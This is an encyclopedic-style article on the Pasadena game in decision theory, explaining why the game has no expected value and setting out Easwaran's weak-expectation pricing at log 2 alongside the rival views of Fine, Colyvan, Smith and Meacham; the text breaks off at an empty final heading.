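# Easwaran's weak expectations and the Pasadena game

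## The Pasadena game and why it has no expected value

The Pasadena game is an imaginary gamble on the tosses of a fair coin. Its possible payoffs alternate between gains and losses and grow without limit, and the usual method of valuing a gamble gives it no value. In *Vexing expectations* (2004), Harris Nover and Alan Hájek presented the game as a problem for decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. In an influential 2008 reply, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed that the game is worth log 2 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69), because its average payoff over many plays is very probably near that figure.

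### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The usual way to value a gamble is to calculate its expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the products. A bet that pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3, so by this standard it is worth buying at any price below 3 and at no price above. Nover and Hájek measure payoffs in units of utility, or how much an outcome is worth to the player. A payoff of 8 is therefore exactly twice as good as a payoff of 4, which need not be true of money.

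Part of the case for expected value is that if a gamble has a finite expected value, the average payoff over a long series of independent plays almost certainly comes close to it (the law of large numbers). The rest of the case comes from axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions must rank them by expected utility. One of these conditions is Independence. In Goodsell's formulation (*Symmetries of Value*, 2025), if one gamble is at least as good as another, mixing each with the same chance of a third gamble doesn't change that. The basic result covers gambles with finitely many outcomes.

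With infinitely many outcomes, the products may have no definite sum. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, call a sum well defined when every order of addition gives the same total. We can check this by adding the positive and negative numbers separately. In the series 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, the positive numbers add up to 4/3 and the negative numbers to −2/3, so the sum is 2/3 in any order. If only one of the two parts is infinite, the sum is infinite in any order. If both are infinite, the sum is not well defined.

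In the older St Petersburg game, only the positive part of the expected value is infinite. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins 2^n if that happens on toss n. The probability of a first heads on toss n is 1/2^n, so each outcome adds exactly 1 to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is infinite. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713 with a die in place of the coin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The paradox is that a player who follows expected value should pay any finite price for one play, although the game has a 3/4 chance of paying no more than 4.

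That advice is strange, but Hájek and Nover later gave a reason for taking it seriously, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose the host ends the game after ten tosses without heads. This shortened game is worth 10, and the full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so the full game must be worth more than 10. The same argument with a cut-off at eleven tosses shows that it must be worth more than 11, and so on for every higher cut-off.

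### The payoffs

The Pasadena game uses the same coin and stopping rule. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss n | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.58 |
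| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 | 0.78 |

In each row the 2^n in the payoff cancels the 2^n in the probability and leaves 1/n, with a plus sign for odd n and a minus sign for even n. The expected value, if there is one, is therefore the sum of the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

The running total moves up and down in smaller and smaller steps and settles at log 2, but log 2 is not the expected value, because the gains and the losses each have an infinite total. The losses, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ..., add up to half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no finite total. After the first two terms of that series, the next two (1/3 + 1/4) add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Each of the gains, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., is larger than the corresponding loss (1 against 1/2, 1/3 against 1/4), so their total is infinite as well.

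Stopping the Pasadena game after ten tosses gives a shortened game with an expected value of about 0.65, and stopping after eleven gives about 0.74. Unlike the corresponding figures for the St Petersburg game, these are neither lower nor upper bounds on the value of the full game, because the omitted outcomes include both gains and losses.

### The same numbers in another order

The series has the total log 2 only in the order in which the table lists its terms. Suppose that one instead takes two gains for every loss:

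(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + ...

Every term of the original series turns up here exactly once, with its sign unchanged. Yet the total is 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04. A short calculation confirms it. Write the original series, which adds up to log 2, and under it write half of the same series, spaced out with zeros:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + ... = log 2

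0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + ... = 0.5 log 2

When we add the two lines column by column, the −1/2 and the +1/2 cancel, the two quarters combine into −1/2, the sixths cancel, and the two eighths combine into −1/4. The result is the rearranged series, 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ..., so its total must be log 2 plus half of log 2.

Other mixtures of gains and losses give other totals. Repeatedly taking p gains and then q losses gives a sum of log 2 + 0.5 log(p/q). With one gain for every two losses, the sum is half of log 2, about 0.35. With one gain for every four losses, it is exactly 0, so the game would seem to be worth nothing.

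A series is conditionally convergent when it has a finite total in one order but would have an infinite total if all its terms were positive. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of any such series can be reordered to give any total. To get a total of 1, for example, one adds gains until the total passes 1 (1 + 1/3 = 1.33), then adds losses until it falls below 1 (1.33 - 1/2 = 0.83). The next gain, 1/5, raises the total to 1.03, and the next loss, 1/4, lowers it to 0.78. The gains and the losses each have an infinite total on their own, so there are always enough left to cross the target again. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total gets closer and closer to 1. The same method works for a target of 345 or minus a million, and raising or lowering the target without limit along the way sends the total to plus or minus infinity.

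### Why Nover and Hájek think this matters

Mathematicians already knew this. Nover and Hájek add an argument that no order of summation is better justified than the others, which they illustrate with a story. The host has written the payoffs on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. If the first heads is on toss 1, the player gets 2, and so on. The host drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is unchanged, since the cards still specify the same payoff for each outcome. But a player who calculates the expected value by going through the cards in their new order may get a different total. If expected value is to measure the game's worth, it cannot depend on the order of the cards, so strictly the game has no expected value.

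The undefined expectation is a problem because a person offered the game must still accept or decline, and decision theory, as Nover and Hájek put it, "goes silent when we want it to speak". *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a choice between the Pasadena game and a sure payoff of 100. An undefined number is neither more nor less than 100, so a theory that ranks options by expectation alone has to permit either choice. For the same reason, it has to permit either choice when the alternative to the game is a sure loss of a million.

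Nover and Hájek also reject two ways of keeping such games out of the theory. One is to allow only finitely many states of the world, which would end the series after some last toss. The other is to cap utility. If no payoff can exceed C in size, toss n contributes at most C/2^n, so the contributions have a finite total whatever their signs, and their order no longer matters. Either restriction removes the puzzle, but only by excluding from decision theory a game whose rules anyone can follow.

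A more practical objection is that nobody could honestly offer such a gamble. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised this objection to the St Petersburg game, since the host would need an indefinitely large bank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek and Smithson reply that the St Petersburg problem is contagious, because a player who gives the host's promise any positive probability, however small, already faces an infinite expected value. The Pasadena game has a similar effect. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing it divides every gain and every loss in the series by a billion, but the total gains and the total losses both remain infinite. An otherwise ordinary option with that chance attached therefore has no expected value either.

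### Does the order of the tosses count?

The obvious reply is that one order does stand out, the order in which the coin is tossed. Baker (2007) defends a view of this general kind in *Putting Expectations In Order*. On Baker's account, standard decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the game, rather than none, because it is sensitive to order, as it should be. Whether the theory gives no verdict or conflicting ones depends mostly on how expected value is defined. The game has no expected value if the total must be the same in every order, but accepting whatever total the written order produces gives one for each way of writing the series. The claim that order *should* count matters more, because if the order of the tosses is the right one, the game is worth log 2 and the paradox is resolved.

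It is hard to see what would make that order the right one, since the terms of the series are alternatives and the player receives only one of the payoffs. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, are more willing than most to let order matter. They hold that when good and bad things occur at different times, a sum should respect the sequence, and they accept log 2 for a version of the game with one toss a day and the payoff a second after the deciding toss. Then they change the timetable. The first toss happens now, the second in half an hour, and the third a quarter of an hour after that, with each wait half as long as the last, so that all the tosses fit within an hour. The player's win or loss is settled at the two-hour mark. Every possible payoff now falls at the same moment, so the payoffs have no order in time to respect.

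The Pasadena game can also be played without coin tosses. For the St Petersburg game, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests replacing the coin with a dart thrown at the line from 0 to 1, and the same can be done here. A dart in the first half of the line pays 2, one in the next quarter costs 2, one in the next eighth pays 8/3, and so on. The probabilities and payoffs are those of the Pasadena game, but a single throw decides the outcome. Anyone who argues from the order of events would have to value the dart game differently from the coin game, or else explain why the dart player should add up the segments from left to right.

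Another limitation of adding in the order of the tosses is that it gives no value for Baker's own new example, the alternating St Petersburg game. In Goodsell's version, the player loses 2 if the first heads comes on toss 1, wins 4 if on toss 2, loses 8 if on toss 3, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives −1, +1, −1, +1, and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 without ever settling. Baker regards this game, unlike Pasadena, as genuinely paradoxical.

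### The Altadena game

Nover and Hájek's companion example, the Altadena game, makes it harder to accept that the Pasadena game has no price. It adds 1 to every Pasadena payoff, so the possible results are 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 and so on. Altadena therefore pays more than Pasadena whichever toss brings the first heads. Almost everyone accepts the principle of statewise dominance, according to which an option that pays more in every state is better. Sprenger and Heesen therefore conclude in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that Altadena is better than Pasadena, whatever the right price of either may be.

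Expected value cannot rank Altadena above Pasadena, even though Altadena pays 1 more in every outcome. The extra 1 adds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 to the sum, but the gains and the losses each remain infinite, so Altadena has no expected value either. Adding up both games in the order of the tosses puts Altadena ahead, at 1.69 against 0.69. But adding up Altadena with sixteen losses to each gain, while leaving Pasadena in toss order, puts Altadena behind, at 0.31. Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that the standard axioms of expected utility do not settle the ranking either, since they allow a person to prefer Pasadena.

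Adding statewise dominance to the theory as a further rule would rank this pair of games but settle very little else. The rule does not determine a price for either game, and it does not apply when one game pays more than another in every state but a single improbable one. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) concede that current decision theory leaves the value of the Pasadena game indeterminate, and suggest that further axioms about preference might determine it.

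This leaves open what one play of the Pasadena game is worth and how the game compares with other gambles. Assigning a finite value to every game would answer both questions, but games can be compared without such values. For example, adding 1 to every prize in the St Petersburg game leaves its expected value infinite, yet the new game is plainly better.

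## How Easwaran values the game by its long-run average

The average payoff over many plays is part of the case for expected value, and it can also help price a game that has no expected value. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggests that this long-run average constrains what a single play is worth. In the Pasadena game, the average approaches log 2, but only in the weaker of two senses that probability theory distinguishes.

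### The strong law and the weak law

Suppose that someone plays a gamble X over and over, each play independent of the others, and let A_n be the average payoff of the first n plays. If X has a finite expected value E(X), the strong law of large numbers holds:

P(A_n → E(X) as n → ∞) = 1

So does the weak law, for any margin ε > 0, however small:

P(|A_n − E(X)| < ε) → 1 as n → ∞

As Vallentyne and Lauwers explain, the strong and weak laws differ in whether the limit is taken inside the probability or outside it. Under the strong law, the average over an infinite run of plays converges to E(X) with probability 1. The weak law concerns the average after a finite number of plays, n. For any ε > 0, the probability that this average lies within ε of E(X) approaches 1 as n grows.

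Convergence of the weak kind can hold even when convergence of the strong kind fails. Suppose a machine breaks down on day n with probability 1/n, independently of what happens on other days. It has a 99.9% chance of working on day 1,000, and this chance approaches 100% as the days go on, so convergence of the weak kind holds. But the breakdown probabilities 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... have an infinite total, and when the probabilities of independent events have an infinite total, infinitely many of those events happen with probability 1 (the second Borel–Cantelli lemma). The machine therefore breaks down infinitely many times with probability 1, and convergence of the strong kind fails.

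Easwaran turns the two laws into definitions by replacing E(X) with an unknown number v. The strong expectation of X is the v for which P(A_n → v) = 1. The weak expectation is the v for which P(|A_n − v| < ε) → 1 for every ε > 0. If a gamble has a finite strong expectation, its weak expectation is the same number, because an average that converges to v eventually stays within any given margin of v. A gamble has at most one weak expectation, because its average can't be very likely to be close to each of two different numbers.

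Strong expectation gives no finite values that expected value doesn't already give. Roch proves in *Laws of large numbers* that if the expected absolute value of the payoff is infinite, the probability that the average converges to a finite number is 0. The long-run average can therefore give the Pasadena game a finite value only through the weak expectation.

### The test, and why the answer is log 2

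Nobody needs to simulate a game to find out whether it has a weak expectation. Geyer (2013), in *The Weak Law of Large Numbers*, restates a theorem from William Feller's 1971 textbook on probability, according to which X has the finite weak expectation v if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Thin tails: x × P(|X| > x) tends to 0 as x grows.
- Convergent truncated means: if we replace every payoff above n in absolute value by 0, the expected value of what remains tends to v as n grows.

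The proof shows why these are the right conditions. The version in Zhou (2022), *Lecture 15*, takes n plays and ignores any payoff larger than n in absolute value. Each play has probability P(|X| > n) of producing such a payoff, so the chance that ignoring them changes the average is at most n × P(|X| > n). With thin tails, that chance approaches 0 as n grows. The remaining payoffs are no larger than n, so their average has a finite variance (a measure of spread), which thin tails also push towards 0. The average is therefore increasingly likely to be close to the truncated mean and, if the truncated means have a limit, to that limit.

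The Pasadena game meets both conditions. A payoff exceeds 2^n/n in absolute value only if the first heads comes after toss n, which has probability 1/2^n (for n of 2 or more). At x = 2^n/n, then,

x × P(|X| > x) = (2^n/n) × (1/2^n) = 1/n

As x rises from there to the next payoff size, 2^(n+1)/(n+1), the probability stays at 1/2^n, so the product is always below 2/(n+1). The product therefore tends to 0, so the tails are thin. Truncating the game at 2^n/n leaves the first n outcomes, whose expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ... ± 1/n. These truncated means tend to log 2, so the weak expectation of the Pasadena game is log 2.

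This is the total of the series when its terms are added in the order of the tosses. Nobody chose that order. Truncation brings in outcomes by the size of their payoffs, as Vallentyne and Lauwers note, and in this game the payoffs grow with the number of tosses. The version with a dart in place of the coin gets the same value, because the test uses only payoffs and probabilities. By contrast, the rearrangement with two gains for every loss adds up to 1.04. By the time it has included the losses up to toss 20, the largest of which is about 52,000, it has included the gains up to toss 39, the largest of which is about 14 billion. In a run long enough to make losses of 52,000 likely, gains of 14 billion are still extremely unlikely, so the run's average payoff doesn't reflect them.

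Vallentyne and Lauwers present this as a contrast with Nover and Hájek, who hold that no order is privileged. It answers them only in part, because the description of a single play still picks out no order. The theorem shows that repeated play does, so log 2 is the right price for the game if repeated play is the right guide to its value.

The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on every play, so its average is always 1 higher and its weak expectation is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. Ranking the two games by weak expectation therefore agrees with statewise dominance. Weak expectations also rank the Pasadena game against sure amounts, which expected value could not do. A sure 100 is better than the game, and the game is better than a sure loss of a million.

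Weak expectations also handle small chances of playing the game. Vallentyne and Lauwers mention a puzzle in which a person chooses between pizza and Chinese food, and each option carries some chance of a Pasadena game. Neither dinner has an expected value, but both have weak expectations, and a one-in-a-billion chance of the game adds a billionth of log 2 to a dinner's value.

### An average that never settles

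The Pasadena game behaves much like the machine that keeps breaking down. With probability 1, there are infinitely many plays on which the payoff is larger, in absolute value, than the number of the play, such as a payoff of more than 50 on play 50. This is because the probabilities of such a payoff on each play add up to infinity. About 2^m/m whole numbers lie between 2^m/m and the next payoff size, and a payoff exceeds any one of them in absolute value with probability 1/2^m. The plays with those numbers therefore add roughly 1/m to the total, which grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., without limit.

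Each payoff larger than k on play k moves the average by about 1 or more, because the payoff is divided among k plays. An average that was settling at some number could not keep making jumps of that size forever, so the game has no finite strong expectation.

According to Sprenger and Heesen, Easwaran proves in an appendix that, with probability 1, the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. The same conclusion follows from an older theorem. In *The strong law of large numbers when the mean is undefined*, Erickson (1973) considered gambles whose gains and losses both have infinite totals. He found that with probability 1 the average either goes to plus infinity, goes to minus infinity, or swings without bound in both directions. An average that is very probably near log 2 after many plays can't go to plus or minus infinity, so it must swing without bound in both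 directions.

These swings are consistent with a weak expectation because they become rarer. Another swing always comes eventually, but its timing varies from run to run, and the average after a large, fixed number of plays is very probably close to log 2.

The number of plays has to be very large, because even in 2^20 plays a single payoff can shift the average by more than 1. This happens if the payoff exceeds 2^20 in size, which requires the first heads to come on toss 25 or later. The probability of that is 1/2^24 on each play and about 6% over the whole run. The figures in the following table are calculated directly from the rules of the game, not taken from the literature.

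| Number of plays | First heads needed on toss | Chance that some single payoff shifts the average by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 14 or later | 12% |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 25 or later | 6% |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 36 or later | 3% |
| 2^60 (about a billion billion) | 67 or later | 1.6% |

One has to square the number of plays to halve the chance. By contrast, no single payoff from an ordinary bet that pays 10 or loses 4 can move the average of a million plays by more than about 0.00001.

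### From many plays to one

The mathematics so far concerns long runs, but the person in Nover and Hájek's problem plays only once. Easwaran connects the two by asking what happens to someone who repeatedly pays the wrong price. If the game costs 0.70 a play, a little more than log 2, then over enough plays the average payoff will very probably be below 0.70 and the player will have lost money overall. At 0.68 a play, the player will very probably have gained. Easwaran concludes, in a passage that Sprenger and Heesen quote, that log 2 should also guide someone who plays only once.

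The passage moves from a fact about many plays to advice about one, and Sprenger and Heesen suggest a possible justification. The repeated plays are independent and indistinguishable, so if log 2 is the right price per play for a long series, the explanation must lie in the individual game, because the series consists only of such games. The reasoning resembles the long-run case for expected value. The weak and strong laws also give much the same assurance to a player who will stop after a fixed number of plays, since under either there is a high probability that the final average is close to the price.

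But the number of plays must be fixed in advance. With an ordinary bet, someone who overpays every time will, with probability 1, eventually fall behind for good. In the Pasadena game, however, the average takes arbitrarily high values, so a player with unlimited credit who could stop at any time would eventually be ahead at any price. A host with the same freedom would also eventually be ahead, however little the host charged.

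Easwaran puts the proposal cautiously. Fine had shown that the standard axioms are consistent with any value for the game, so the appeal to the long run requires a further constraint. Easwaran writes only that it "might be reasonable to believe" in one, and Sprenger and Heesen observe that he gives no final verdict on the approach. Later summaries can sound firmer. For example, Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, describes him as arguing that we should measure the value of an individual play by the weak expectation.

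### Games without a finite weak expectation

Easwaran acknowledges that some games have neither a strong nor a weak expectation, and the test identifies the games to which his method gives no finite price. The St Petersburg game fails because its tails are slightly too fat. Its payoff exceeds 2^n with probability 1/2^n, so the product of the two is 1 at every payoff size. Dividing the payoffs by n, as in the Pasadena game, reduces the product to 1/n, which is enough to pass the test. In 2^20 plays of St Petersburg, the chance that at least one payoff exceeds 2^20 is about 63%, and the chance that at least one exceeds 2^30 in 2^30 plays is also about 63%.

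Since the St Petersburg game has no losses, its average goes to infinity with probability 1, by another theorem that Roch proves. The growth is slow, since the average of n plays divided by the base-2 logarithm of n converges in probability to 1. Zhou concludes that 10 is arguably a fair price for someone who plans to play a thousand times. By the same reasoning, the price would be 20 for a million plays. The long-run behavior of the average therefore gives a different price for each number of plays, and no finite price for a single play.

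Baker's alternating St Petersburg game has payoffs of the same sizes, so its tails are just as fat. It also fails the other condition, because its truncated means are the running totals, which never converge. A symmetric game that Vallentyne and Lauwers describe suggests that fat tails alone can prevent a game from having a weak expectation. It offers a gain of 4 and a loss of 4 with probability 1/4 each, a gain and a loss of 8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. If each gain and its matching loss are truncated together, every truncated mean is 0. But the tails are too fat for the average of many plays to converge in probability to 0, so the game has no weak expectation.

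Alexander's *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (2012) brought the Agnesi game, which can pay any real number, into this debate. A spinner one unit away from an endless straight wall stops at a random angle facing the wall. The payoff is the distance from the nearest point of the wall to the point where the spinner is aimed, positive to the right and negative to the left. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* gives the probability density of a payoff v as 1/(π(1 + v²)), the Cauchy distribution. For large x, the probability of a payoff beyond x in either direction is about 2/(πx). This probability multiplied by x tends to 2/π, or about 0.64, rather than 0.

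Repetition does not narrow this distribution, because the average of any number of independent plays has exactly the same distribution as one play. A single payoff lies outside the range from −1 to 1 half of the time, and so does the average of a million payoffs. The long-run average therefore gives no support for valuing the game at 0, even though the game is symmetric. It does support a value of 0 for another symmetric gamble, which Geyer constructs. In that gamble, the chance of a payoff beyond x shrinks in proportion to 1/(x log x), only slightly faster than in the Agnesi game. The gamble still has no expected value, but its tails are thin and its weak expectation is 0.

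Thin tails alone are not enough either. Vallentyne and Lauwers keep the sizes of the Pasadena payoffs and change only the signs. Each payoff has the same sign as the one before it unless that would take the truncated mean below 0 or above 1, in which case the sign flips. The payoffs begin 2, −2, −8/3, 4, 32/5, 64/6, 128/7, −32. The tails are as thin as Pasadena's, but the truncated mean keeps moving back and forth between 0 and 1. It falls to about 0.02 at toss 18, rises to about 0.99 at toss 48, and then falls again, with each rise or fall taking more tosses than the last. Thin tails do guarantee that the average payoff gathers around the truncated mean, so one can predict it fairly well for any given large number of plays, but the prediction is near 0 for some numbers of plays and near 1 for others.

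In their other variant of the Pasadena game, Vallentyne and Lauwers raise every gain by 1% and leave the losses unchanged. The extra gains, 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...), have no finite total, so the truncated means grow without limit. Because the tails are also thin, the game has an infinite weak expectation. The means grow very slowly. For a run of a million plays, the truncated mean is only about 0.02 higher than in the original game, and the mean doesn't reach 1 until the truncation includes outcomes of about 10^26 tosses.

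## Rival answers from Fine, Colyvan and Smith

Easwaran prices the Pasadena game by appeal to repeated play, which is not part of the standard axioms of decision theory, and others tried to avoid that appeal. In *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles* (2008), Terrence Fine argued that the axioms allow any finite price. Mark Colyvan looked for ways to rank games without pricing them, first by statewise dominance in *No Expectations* (2006) and then by the expected difference between their payoffs in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). Nicholas Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that a rational player may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Ignoring them turns Pasadena into a finite game with an ordinary expected value.

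| View | Price of one Pasadena play | Altadena against Pasadena | Pasadena against a sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Any finite number | The player may prefer either | Depends on the price the player has chosen |
| Colyvan, dominance | None | Altadena | No verdict |
| Colyvan, relative expectation | None | Altadena, by exactly 1, if both use the same coin | No verdict |
| Smith | Between 0.5 and 1, depending on the cut-off | Altadena | Whichever is larger, the price or the sure amount |

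### What the standard axioms leave open

Fine works with axioms of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced. A person must rank all gambles in a single consistent order, and the ranking must satisfy Independence. It must also be continuous. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a mixture of A and C is better than B when A is probable enough, and worse than B when C is probable enough. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles as if each had a numerical value V, where the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts:

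V(X with probability p, otherwise Y) = p × V(X) + (1 − p) × V(Y)

Suppose that V equals expected value for every gamble that has a finite one, and that we give the Pasadena game an arbitrary value, say 100. The formula then fixes the value of every mixture of Pasadena with those gambles. For example, a half chance of the game and otherwise nothing must be worth 50. We could have chosen any number instead of 100, because none of these mixtures already had a value to contradict. Even a small chance of Pasadena leaves a gamble without an expected value. The values of Altadena and St Petersburg are also free, since no mixture of Pasadena with gambles of finite expected value has the payoffs and probabilities of either game.

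One might expect Independence to narrow this down, because it lets us take the game apart. Split off the first ten outcomes, which contribute about 0.65, and call the rest of the game T. This is the gamble that a player faces after ten tails in a row, which has probability 1/1024. Then

V(Pasadena) = 0.65 + V(T)/1024

A player who values Pasadena at 100 must value T at about 101,739. The axioms do not exclude this value, though it looks absurd, because T has infinite total gains and losses of its own. Splitting off ten more outcomes does not remove the problem, since what remains after twenty tosses must then be worth about 104 million. Independence lets us split a gamble only finitely many times, which in this game always leaves a remainder.

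The case for stopping there is that these axioms are a large part of the reason for using expected value at all, so someone who demands more of a rational person than they require needs a further argument. Fine's view still allows the player to choose. A player who values the game at 5 must prefer it to a sure 4 and must prefer a sure 6 to it. Another player who values it at minus a million would be just as coherent.

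Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations* (2008), accept the mathematics but treat the result as a *reductio* of the standard theory (an argument that refutes it by showing what it allows). One permitted ranking puts Pasadena above both Altadena and St Petersburg. Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena on every outcome, and St Petersburg pays the same as Pasadena if the first toss is heads and more otherwise. A person with that ranking would trade either game for Pasadena, even though Pasadena can never pay more. Hájek and Nover conclude that the theory needs new axioms.

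This reply is convincing about the ranking but much less so about the price. An axiom of statewise dominance would rule out the offending preferences, but it would still let someone value Pasadena at 100 and Altadena at 101. A gamble that paid at least as much as Pasadena in every state would have infinite expected gains, and one that never paid more than Pasadena would have infinite expected losses, so neither could have a finite expected value. Dominance therefore sets no upper or lower limit on the price.

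### Whether the choice is well posed

Colyvan first argued, in 2006, that the question of whether to play Pasadena is ill-posed, so no answer is missing. This view has some merit. The sum that is supposed to give the game's price has no value, just as 1 divided by 0 has none, and nobody thinks arithmetic is defective for that reason.

A player can tell which of the Altadena and Pasadena games is better without calculating their expected values. Colyvan concluded that dominance reasoning should be a separate rule alongside expected value, one that can give the correct result where expected value fails. This is a kind of pluralism, in which no single rule covers every decision.

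In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover rebut the charge that the problem is ill-posed. The analogy with division by zero is weaker than it looks, because someone who asks for 1/0 can drop the question, but a person who is offered the game will either play or not. The rules also specify a payoff and a probability for every outcome, which is normally all a decision problem needs. It is also awkward to treat Pasadena as a proper option when the alternative is Altadena but not when the alternative is keeping one's money.

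Hájek and Nover are friendlier to the pluralism. They end by allowing for many more decision rules than Colyvan's two, and suggest that later research could aim to unify them. Dominance and expected value need some addition, since together they don't determine even whether to choose the game or a sure loss of a million.

### Comparing games without pricing them

Relative expectation, Colyvan's proposal of 2008, extends dominance to cases where one option is better in most states but not all. Standard theory calculates the expected value of each option and then compares the two numbers. Colyvan reverses the steps. For options X and Y that depend on the same states of the world, one first subtracts the payoffs in each state s and then takes the expected value of the differences:

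R(X, Y) = sum over all states s of P(s) × (X(s) − Y(s))

X is better if the result is positive, and Y if it is negative. As with ordinary expected value, the total must be the same in every order of addition. When both options have finite expected values, the result is the difference between those values, so the new rule agrees with the ordinary one wherever both apply.

Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, so the infinite gains and losses cancel when we subtract one game's payoffs from the other's state by state. This makes Altadena better by exactly 1, even though neither game has an expected value.

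Vallentyne and Lauwers give an example of two games that dominance cannot rank. They reduce the first payoff of the St Petersburg game from 2 to 1.8 and raise all the others by 1. The new game is worse in one state and better in every other. Its expectation relative to the old game is 0.4 (−0.1 from the first state plus 0.5 from the rest), so it is the better game. They conclude that it would be worth paying 0.4 to exchange the old game for the new one.

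Relative expectation fails when the alternative to Pasadena is a sure amount. Against a sure 0, the difference in each state is the Pasadena payoff, so the total again depends on the order of addition. Any other sure amount, whether a gain of 100 or a loss of a million, only shifts the difference in each state by a constant, so the total gains and total losses remain infinite. Since the price of a game is the sure amount exactly as good as it, relative expectation gives Pasadena no price.

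How serious this is depends on how one reads the rule. According to Vallentyne and Lauwers, Colyvan held that X is at least as good as Y *only if* the relative expectation exists and is not negative. On that reading, Pasadena is not at least as good as losing a million for certain, because the relative expectation is undefined. That is hard to believe. Vallentyne and Lauwers reject the "only if" and keep the "if", so the rule leaves the comparison open when the relative expectation is undefined, and another rule can decide it.

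### Games that use different coins

Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019) describes a less obvious limitation of relative expectation. Suppose one coin decides the Altadena game and another decides the Pasadena game, so that a state of the world must specify the results for both. In the states where the Altadena coin lands heads on the first toss, Altadena pays 3, but the Pasadena coin still runs through all its possible results. The differences between 3 and the Pasadena payoffs have infinite positive and negative totals. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, and the theory no longer ranks Altadena above Pasadena.

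For the same reason, the rule cannot rank two Pasadena games with separate coins as equally good. A similar problem arises when two dinners each carry a small chance of a Pasadena game. If the same coin decides the game whichever dinner one chooses, the game cancels and only the food matters, but if each dinner has its own coin, the rule cannot compare the dinners. Weak expectation avoids this problem because it depends only on payoffs and probabilities. In practice, options rarely share all their risks. Wilkinson argues that many proposed extensions of expected value theory, among which he lists Colyvan's, cannot compare the options that people actually face.

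Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that relative expectation goes some way towards solving the problems but does not solve them all. They consider a choice between a bet that pays 5 if a coin lands heads and a bet that pays 6 if a die lands on an even number. Meacham reports that they suggest identifying states with the same probability, here heads with even. The die bet is then better by 0.5, as it should be. In the two-coin case, the method pairs a first heads on toss n of one coin with a first heads on toss n of the other, and Altadena is again better by 1.

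Meacham has two objections. First, we need not describe the coin and the die separately. A full description has four states, such as heads with an even number, which leaves nothing to pair. Second, a tiny change in probability can break the pairing. If the Altadena game's first outcome were a millionth more probable and its second a millionth less, neither would have an exact partner in the Pasadena game. The comparison would then fail, although so small a change should hardly matter.

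Meacham's own method matches payoffs by quantile, or rank in the distribution, and ignores which states produce them. One lists each game's payoffs from lowest to highest and gives each a width equal to its probability, so that the whole list has width 1. Let u_X(x) be the payoff of X at point x along this line. The relative value of X over Y is then the area between the two lists:

∫ (u_X(x) − u_Y(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

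Altadena's payoff is Pasadena's plus 1 at every point, so the area is 1 whether or not the games share a coin. Altering two of Altadena's probabilities by a millionth changes the area only to 1.000004. When Pasadena is compared with a sure 0, however, the area is infinite both above and below the axis, so quantile matching alone gives Pasadena no price. Meacham has to add a truncation rule to get one.

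Ignoring the states also causes a problem in the St Petersburg game. Suppose that after the game ends, the player stakes the winnings on one more fair toss, doubling them on heads and losing them on tails. The chances of winning 4, 8, 16 and so on are the same as before, but the half chance of winning 2 becomes a half chance of winning 0. Matching by quantile therefore makes the original game better by 1, even though staking the winnings on a fair toss looks like an even bet, whatever their size. By the same matching, the original game is also better by 1 than a version that doubles on tails instead. In every state, the average of the heads and tails versions is exactly the St Petersburg payoff, so the average of the two gambles is better than either of them.

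Meacham accepts this. He holds that an even bet leaves value unchanged in all finite cases but not in all infinite ones, whereas it is close to undeniable that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally choiceworthy. Colyvan's original rule avoids the odd result only because the relative expectation of the two gambles is undefined.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

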